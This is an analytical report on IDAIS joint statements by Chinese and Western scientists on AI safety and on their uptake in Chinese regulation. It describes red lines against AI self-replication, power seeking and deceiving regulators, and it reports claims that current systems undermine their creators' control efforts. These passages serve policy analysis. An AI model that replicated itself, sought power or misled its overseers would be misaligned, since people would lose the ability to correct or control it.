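# Chinese scientists' joint statements on AI safety and their uptake in Chinese policy

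## Who makes AI policy in China, and what counts as uptake?

Since 2023, senior Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars have signed joint statements with foreign colleagues warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Most of the statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began that year. In the same period, a Chinese standards committee issued three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and leading Chinese developers signed safety pledges. The scientists may have influenced these steps, but the timing alone does not show this. Chinese agencies publish many documents about AI, most of them non-binding, and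 at least one of the scientists' central ideas appeared in an official text before the first IDAIS meeting.

Three terms recur in these debates. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counted in 2023 may not count now. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A red line is a capability or behaviour that people should not permit in any AI system, such as copying itself to other computers without permission.

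### Who decides

The Communist Party holds political power in China, led by the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group around Xi Jinping. The Party steers the ministries through commissions that its leaders chair and through Party committees within state bodies, but it rarely writes AI rules itself. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 map of the system by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, shows that ministries and agencies write almost all the regulations, while the bodies above them give direction and approval. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) similarly concludes that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the specifics. Both accounts come from researchers outside China, and Sheehan warns that parts of his map are informed speculation.

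The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue regulations that rank just below laws, but its main contributions on AI have been plans. The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the 2025 AI+ initiative aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call such plans "wish lists". Ministries have considerable freedom in deciding how to act on them.

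The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency for binding rules. It began by managing internet content and became the lead author and enforcer of China's rules on algorithms and AI models. It is also a Party body, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The CAC helped draft the latest amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in its role as the commission's office, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. So a scientist who wants legal duties for AI developers will probably have to persuade an agency whose main concern is online content.

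The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is the CAC's main counterweight. ChatGPT's debut in late 2022 showed how far Chinese models had fallen behind, and the leadership apparently responded by asking the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody has announced this role, and Sheehan could not establish how it works or how well it works. The clearest sign of it is that the NDRC was the second signatory to the generative AI rules of July 2023, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025).

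The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry that studies AI policy and tests models, does part of that work. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the early AI plans. It still funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is heading, but it has had a smaller role in domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe both ministries as more lenient than the CAC, and in 2025 they expected a weak economy to strengthen the ministries. In Sheehan's later map, the CAC and the NDRC stand slightly above their peers.

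TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and turns broad rules into technical tests that companies can run. It issues the Framework and has also set up a working group on AI safety and security, which Sheehan thinks is likely to become central to how the Chinese state deals with frontier risks.

The Asia Society analysts found no Chinese body that both specialises in judging frontier risks and has authority across the fields those risks affect. Specialists at CAICT and TC260 can describe a dangerous capability but cannot forbid it. The CAC can issue bans, but it built its expertise on content. The analysts found much the same problem in Washington.

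### Which documents anyone has to obey

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, ranks the country's legal instruments. The Constitution comes first, then laws from the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee, then State Council regulations, then the rules of ministries and agencies. The ranking does not include frameworks, pledges or Party decisions, although Party decisions steer everything in it.

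| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example on AI | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Party leadership | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | An official may face Party discipline; a company breaks no law |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Fines and other penalties |
| Ministry measure | CAC, usually with several ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI, July 2023 | Warning, public criticism, order to correct, suspension of the service; heavier penalties where a law provides them |
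| National standard | Standards bodies, with TC260 drafting those on cybersecurity | Security tests for generative AI | Usually nothing directly, but the company may fail a regulator's check |
| Voluntary framework | TC260 | The Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Nothing |
| Industry pledge | Companies, through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Nothing in law; perhaps embarrassment |

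The Party decision in the table came from the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. Party leaders there called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Officials have to act on this instruction, but it sets no rules for developers. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, judged in *AI Safety in China* (2025) that officials would certainly implement the provision, but that the steps remained unclear.

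Laws carry much heavier penalties. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, an operator of critical infrastructure that neglects its security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) if the consequences are especially grave. The maximum fine for other network operators rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). The amendment also added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, computing power and training data. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described this as part of a shift away from a single comprehensive AI law. The State Council had included such a law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but work on it stalled. China still had none in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026),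 although the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng had just promised to speed up the work.

The missing law matters because Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars ministries from adding to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC therefore based its generative AI measures on existing statutes about cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Regulators punish violations under those statutes. For violations those statutes do not cover, they can issue warnings, criticism and orders to correct, or order suspension in serious cases. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* noted that the final version dropped the fines of up to 100,000 yuan proposed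 in the April 2023 draft. A duty to test models for loss of control would also need a legal basis, and legislators did not write the statutes on networks and data with that risk in mind.

Standards are harder to classify. MIIT counted nearly 200 key AI standards in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Qiao-Franco and van Beek class AI standards as non-binding guidelines, which is right for most of them, but China also has a smaller class of mandatory national standards. Regulators can enforce even a non-binding text in practice by testing models against it. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public must register them with the government, and the process includes assessing the model with a bank of questions that cover the risks TC260 listed in a February 2024 technical document. Regulators get access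 to the model before launch, and both the provincial and the national cyberspace offices have to approve it, so a company that ignored the TC260 document might break no law but still be unable to launch its product. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

The Framework has no such check behind it, and Concordia AI says explicitly that the document is not a formal standard. It could still matter later because, according to Sheehan, its list of risks now serves as the roadmap for batches of new TC260 standards. The industry pledge of December 2024 is weaker still, because the companies set no dates for carrying it out.

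### One word for safety and security

Much of the argument over what Chinese officials mean is about the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". Officials can use it for a model that escapes its operators' control, a stolen database, a chatbot that discusses forbidden political topics, or a threat to the state. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

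*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so the choice of English word can make a routine sentence look like alarm about frontier AI, or hide real alarm. For years Party leaders have said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan reads the older uses as referring to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though "safe and controllable" sounds to a Western reader like a remark about loss of control. Official translators used "safety" in the Third Plenum decision, whereas the English versions of some earlier documents used "security". Concordia AI pointed out this change, but it is a hint at best. It is more reliable to look at what an official *anquan* assessment examines.

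### The rules in mid-2023

By that test, Chinese AI regulation on the eve of the first IDAIS meeting mainly governed content. The CAC had written three sets of rules: on recommendation algorithms (in force from March 2022), on deepfakes (January 2023) and on generative AI (issued in July 2023, in force that August). The CAC required safety/security assessments, but to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed people's economic and social rights. Platforms had to promote "positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce, and providers of generative AI had to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The rules also imposed duties on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Assessment and filing requirements applied to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a test of political reach, not of how capable or dangerous a model is. The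 generative AI measures did not cover research and development that was not offered to the public, so a company could train a model of any strength in-house without being subject to them.

The CAC had wanted stricter rules. Its April draft would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final text instead requires effective measures to improve accuracy. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the leadership was willing to give up some control in order to catch up, because the economy was weak and Chinese models were behind.

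In September 2021, MOST's expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were soft law from a single ministry, and Sheehan cautions against treating them as the view of the Party leadership. Still, they predate IDAIS by two years, so the same phrase in a later Chinese document is poor evidence that the joint statements had an effect. However, some of the same people were promoting the idea through both official and scientific channels. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, went on to co-write a 2023 paper on extreme AI risks with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

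### Four grades of uptake

Given all this, "China has taken up the scientists' ideas" could mean very different things. Suppose that a joint statement asks developers to test frontier models for signs that they could escape control. The Chinese state could respond in four ways, each a different grade of uptake:

1. The idea is repeated. A leader or official endorses such testing in a speech.
2. It goes into a non-binding document, such as a plan, a voluntary framework or a recommended standard.
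3. It gets an institution, meaning that some body has the job of developing or running the tests.
4. It becomes a duty. Developers must run the tests, and a regulator can penalise those who do not.

The grades need not come in order, and some cases are hard to place. A Party decision, whatever its political weight, commands officials but puts no obligation on developers, so it belongs in the second grade until it leads to a body or a rule. A recommended standard also belongs there, unless a regulator makes passing it a condition of release, which in effect makes it a duty. An institution that has a name but no capacity to do its job barely qualifies for the third grade.

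A high grade also does not show where an idea came from, since officials may have reached it on their own or borrowed it from a foreign government. To judge an idea's origin, it helps to know what was already in policy at the starting point, mid-2023. By then, control of political content was already a duty, and human control over AI had been in the second grade since 2021.

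## What did Chinese scientists sign, and what did it ask for?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the first joint statement in May 2023, shortly before the CAC finished its generative AI rules. The statement was one sentence long and asked only that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" be "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list of signatories, which included two prominent Chinese researchers, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

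The Center kept its sentence short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the worst risks. Their signatures suggest that Zhang and Zeng took the risk of extinction seriously, but don't show which rules they wanted. Detailed requests began with IDAIS that October.

### Five meetings and their signatories

Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), convened the first IDAIS meeting with Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The series has continued with support from the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs. The names below come from *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI); from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from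 around the world to mitigate extreme risks*; and, for London, from *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Yao's institute at Tsinghua, IIIS.

| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | CHAI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
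| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu Ying, Xue, Wang, Yang Yaodong, Yang Chao, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue, Gao Qiqi, Xu Wei, He, Lu, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Tian Tian, Zhu Yibo, Brian Tse |
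| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (the two whom Tsinghua names) |

The organisers' own list of Venice signatories leaves out Zhang Ya-Qin, probably by mistake. He attended, and IDAIS profiles on the website of FAR.AI, the research non-profit that helped to run the first IDAIS meeting, list him as a signatory.

Twenty-five people based in China signed at least one of the first four statements. The group is small and many of its members work at Tsinghua, so the statements are poor evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general believe. The signatories included Zhang Peng and Tang Jie from the model developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang from ByteDance and Zhu Yibo from StepFun, but their signatures did not bind their employers to anything.

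Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, were the first signatories from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the same meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

### Oxford: registration, audits and shutdown

According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and some of them signed a statement. CHAI published the statement on 31 October 2023, just before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit.

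The signatories wanted governments to require registration from anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of frontier models would have to let independent auditors check their information security and the safety of their models. They would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave.

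The signatories also asked for clear red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately, and governments would cooperate to keep this possible. The signatories did not explain how anyone would do this with an open-source model, whose copies run on machines that its developer does not control. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines.

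The last request was for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and for government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The Chinese version is a little stronger than the English in two places. In English, AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, whereas in Chinese the signatories believe that it will (将). Developers "should" demonstrate safety to regulators' satisfaction in the English version, but in the Chinese they must (必须) do so to get regulators' approval. Both differences may be accidents of translation. Still, the Chinese text comes close to proposing that frontier models be licensed. Its sentence on audits also uses *anquan* twice, for the security of information and for the safety of models.

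### Beijing: five red lines

At Oxford the scientists had asked for red lines without drawing any. Five months later a larger group met in Beijing and drew five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not be able to reproduce itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly agreed to this and help with it. The line covers exact copies and also new systems that are at least about as able as the original.
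- Power seeking: no system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
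- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do. A model that could copy itself without permission would cross the line even if it had never tried to, and a laboratory could in principle detect this ability before release. The line on power seeking concerns how a system behaves, and the word "unduly" doesn't specify how much power is too much. Testers applying the weapons line would have to compare what people can achieve with and without the model, then decide how large a difference counts as substantial. The deception line is needed to make tests for the other lines reliable, because passing them shows little if the model can hide what it can do.

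The scientists also set out how to enforce the lines. They wanted countries to immediately start registering models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability. A government would then learn of a dangerous model during training. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories repeated the request for a third of research budgets, this time from both developers and government funders.

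Their boldest request was to make each country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its regulations. Each country would adopt requirements in line with a global standard, and the audit would decide whether its regulations were good enough. China, like the United States, would have to let outsiders judge its domestic regulation, with exports at stake.

The scientists described their five lines as a partial list and said they would build on it at later meetings. In Venice they referred to the Beijing lines without adding any.

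### Venice: how the rules would work

The Venice meeting produced the fullest account of how a government might regulate frontier developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities, and made three proposals.

The signatories' first request was for emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory, and these authorities would together write a global contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, developer disclosure, and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that would trigger a response). The body could later set standards for verifying that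 states enforced their own rules. Experts and the authorities would also arrange for incident reporting. The signatories wanted states to agree on all this regardless of when advanced AI arrived.

The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, would turn the Beijing red lines into a procedure. Regulators would begin with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be near or over a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The safety case would be a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

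The signatories thought testing alone would not be enough, because tests give only a coarse picture of a model. So they asked governments to require regular testing for dangerous capabilities and independent audits before release, with auditors free to examine a developer's staff, systems and records. Monitoring would continue after release, because models that interact with each other and with users may create risks that earlier tests would miss. It would include automatic checks that shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions its safety case assumed. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do.

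The scientists opened their statement by saying that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A regulator who demanded a high-confidence safety case might therefore have to refuse every sufficiently advanced model until researchers developed that science. Some of the signatories may have wanted this, but they did not say so explicitly.

The third proposal was for governments, philanthropists and companies to pay into global funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify developers' claims without exposing their secrets. States could eventually use the same methods to check each other's claims, such as declarations about large training runs. The signatories mentioned outside audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They pointed to earlier agreements between rival states that relied on trusted verification. They dropped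 the earlier target of one third for safety spending and asked only that the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

The Chinese wording for "global public good" also changed between the two meetings. The Oxford translation had called AI safety a common interest of the world (共同利益). By September 2024 the signatories' Chinese supporters were using 全球公共产品, the standard term for a public good in economics, and the term appeared in the headline of Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

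### Shanghai: deception in existing models

In the first three statements, the scientists treated loss of control as a future danger. In the Shanghai statement of July 2025, they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They cited examples and case studies, according to the IDAIS summary. Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse was among the signatories, saw this as a sign of greater urgency, but noted that much of the rest resembled earlier statements.

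The signatories made three requests. Developers of advanced models would have to give safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community would set red lines that outsiders could verify, and an international body would coordinate standards and checks. Researchers would also work on AI that is safe by design, so that developers would not need to add safeguards to finished systems.

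The Shanghai red lines were to apply to behaviour, meaning actions that an AI must never take, whereas three of the five Beijing lines concerned what an AI is able to do. A behavioural line is easier to accept for a company whose models could do dangerous things but have safeguards against it. It also depends more on catching deception, since a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. This makes the meeting's other subject, models that mislead their developers, central to whether such lines could work.

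### London: misuse and a one-year warning

IDAIS met for a fifth time in April 2026, at the Royal Society in London, and focused mainly on people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full text in Chinese and English. The scientists expected non-state attackers with minimal capacity to gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. The text mentions loss of control only at the end, among broader future risks.

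Some of their requests were narrower versions of older ones. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability, and any model that reached one would have to be tested before release. If the tests gave cause for concern, the developer would delay release while others repaired the weaknesses the model could exploit. The scientists wanted this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered delay particularly important for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once the public has downloaded them. They also asked the leading AI powers to build their own capacity to evaluate models for cyberattack and biological risks, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

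Other requests were new to the series:

- Developers would give trusted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and check the identity of other users of the most capable ones.
- Governments and companies would share signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across borders.
- Developers of open-weight models would filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. The signatories regarded this as a way to buy time, not as a lasting solution.
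- Authorities would get early access to models that might help with biological weapons, and would supervise them in tiers, much as laboratories have graded biosafety levels.
- Countries would coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

The scientists did not renew their requests for registration, red lines or a fixed share of research money. They said they chose their subject because AI-enabled attacks had already begun. They may also have chosen it because Washington and Beijing might find it easier to cooperate against terrorists and criminals than to restrain their own leading developers.

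They also wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks, and that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Such systems are close to the 2024 Beijing red line on cyberattacks, if not over it. The scientists did not say whether any system had crossed the line, and they did not ask anyone to shut one down. The Oxford signatories had wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down.

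### Papers and reports

Chinese scientists also contributed to consensus papers, which vary in how much they ask for. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, is the closest to the IDAIS statements. Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi were among the co-authors. It is the final version of the 2023 paper that Xue co-wrote. It asks developers and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. It also calls for expert government bodies with the power to act, and for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability. Developers would have to make the case that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. The paper counts as much as an IDAIS signature for its four Chinese authors, because co-authors take responsibility for such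 recommendations.

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is a list of research priorities. It came out of a meeting that the Singapore government organised in April 2025, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the planning committee. The participants divided the field into three kinds of work: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which takes account of the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse. A scientist can support either edition without favouring new duties for developers.

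The International AI Safety Reports, which Bengio chairs, ask for even less. They review the scientific evidence and do not recommend particular policies. For the first full report, in January 2025, China nominated Zeng Yi to the advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served as senior advisers. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative. The independent experts had full discretion over the content.

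Because of that discretion, an adviser's name in a report does not mean that the adviser accepts every finding, let alone that the government that nominated them does. Zeng's place on the 2025 panel shows that Beijing was willing to take part in an international review of AI risks, but not that Beijing or Zeng endorsed a policy. None of the requests below therefore come from the reports.

### The requests in one list

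Eight distinct requests run through the IDAIS statements and the *Science* paper:

1. Red lines. Governments agree on what no AI system may do or be able to do, and on how to verify it. Oxford (with immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a line), Beijing (the five lines), Venice and Shanghai.
2. Registration. Developers register models above a set threshold with their government. Oxford, Beijing (training runs as well) and Venice.
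3. Warning thresholds. Regulators set levels of capability at which stricter requirements begin, before a model reaches a red line. Venice, London (for cyberattacks) and the *Science* paper.
4. Independent testing. People outside the company test or audit frontier models before release. Oxford, Venice and London (through the states' own capacity to evaluate models).
5. Proof of safety from developers. The developer has to show that a system is safe, and regulators need not show that it is dangerous. Oxford, Beijing, Venice (as a safety case), Shanghai (as safety assurance) and the *Science* paper.
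6. A share of research money for safety. Developers and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Oxford, Beijing and the *Science* paper, with a looser version in Venice.
7. Emergency preparedness. Authorities track incidents, share warnings and agree in advance on how to respond to a severe one. Oxford (tracking incidents), Venice (the full proposal) and London (sharing warnings of attacks).
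8. An international body. States create an institution that coordinates safety standards and checks compliance with them. Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

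## How can these scientists reach Chinese officials?

Each of the eight requests can become Chinese policy only if someone takes it to the ministries and Party bodies that write the rules. According to Sheehan, scientists are better placed to do this in China than in the United States, where technology executives often dominate the debate. Chinese academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them on new policy, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate.

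Six people are the main links between the joint statements and the Chinese state. Zhou Bowen, the most directly involved of the six in writing standards, is not known to have signed any of the statements.

| Person | IDAIS statements signed | Documented link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London | Public letter from Xi in 2024; met a Politburo member in July 2025 |
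| Zhang Ya-Qin | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London | No known government advisory post |
| Xue Lan | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Advises the State Council; chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance |
| Zeng Yi | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Member of the same committee; co-led a report for a conference that the CAC organises |
| Fu Ying | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
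| Zhou Bowen | None known; attended Shanghai | Directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory; chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |

Tsinghua names only Yao and Zhang as signatories in London, so others in the table may have signed there too.

### The people

Yao has the most prestige. Born in China, he spent thirty years at leading American universities and returned in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua. There he created the Yao Class, a very selective programme whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Xi's letter praised his scientific work. The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing, but not that Xi agrees with his warnings. In July 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful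 species, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated". A year later he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was arriving faster than expected, according to *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025).

Xue Lan, a policy scholar, has the best-documented ties to government. He also led the drafting of a report on AI safety as a global public good, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released at WAIC in July 2024. Two months later, the IDAIS scientists made the same phrase the theme of their Venice statement, which Xue signed. The idea seems to have passed from Chinese policy advisers into a joint statement, rather than the other way around. Xue also addresses foreign politicians. In April 2026, he spoke about existential AI risk at a Capitol Hill meeting convened by Senator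 Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He told the UN Security Council, in a briefing quoted by MIRI, that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody has given a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety.

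Zhang Ya-Qin owes his standing to his careers at Baidu and Tsinghua, and he is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In a December 2025 lecture, he said AGI was 15 to 20 years away but that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium. He also warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would set off unpredictable chains of failures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* noted how specific these warnings were.

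Zhou Bowen first appeared publicly as head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory at WAIC in 2024, where he and Yao argued that research effort urgently needed to shift towards safety. His "45-degree law" holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability. At WAIC a year later, an NDRC official, Huo Fupeng, cited the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. This is a rare case of an official publicly taking up a named scientist's idea, though Huo only praised it. It is not known why Zhou did not sign the Shanghai statement.

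Fu Ying, a diplomat, conveys the scientists' message mainly to people outside China, though her message sometimes differs from theirs. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, and in February 2025 she presented CnAISDA to foreign audiences. In an article for the *South China Morning Post* that month, she disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models, many of the best of which are Chinese. She conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

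### The channels

The most clearly documented route is through advisory committees. The science ministry's committee, which Xue chaired and Zeng belongs to, issued the non-binding 2021 norms on human control. Scientists who feared losing control of AI thus helped produce an official text.

Other committees have been less useful for this purpose. In October 2023 the China Cyberspace Security Association set up a committee on AI safety governance with 58 member organisations, according to Greg Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), who later signed the Beijing red lines, became a vice-chair. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reports that the committee later published a state-promoted collection of Chinese text. Such a collection helps developers but does little to prevent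 a catastrophe.

The most senior audience is the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Party, which sometimes holds study sessions led by an expert. By mid-2025 it had held two on AI. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, led the first, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the second in April 2025. Neither man is on the signatory lists of the first four IDAIS meetings, but both have warned about AI that improves itself. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an AI able to do this repeatedly would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Zheng said at WAIC in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. The Party published a summary of the April session but not his lecture,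 so outsiders cannot tell whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls Xue a key adviser to the State Council, but the record of his work for it, including what he has told it about AI, is not public either. Chinese scholars can also send officials internal memos that they do not publish. No memo on AI risk by any of the six is publicly known, but this does not show whether they have written any.

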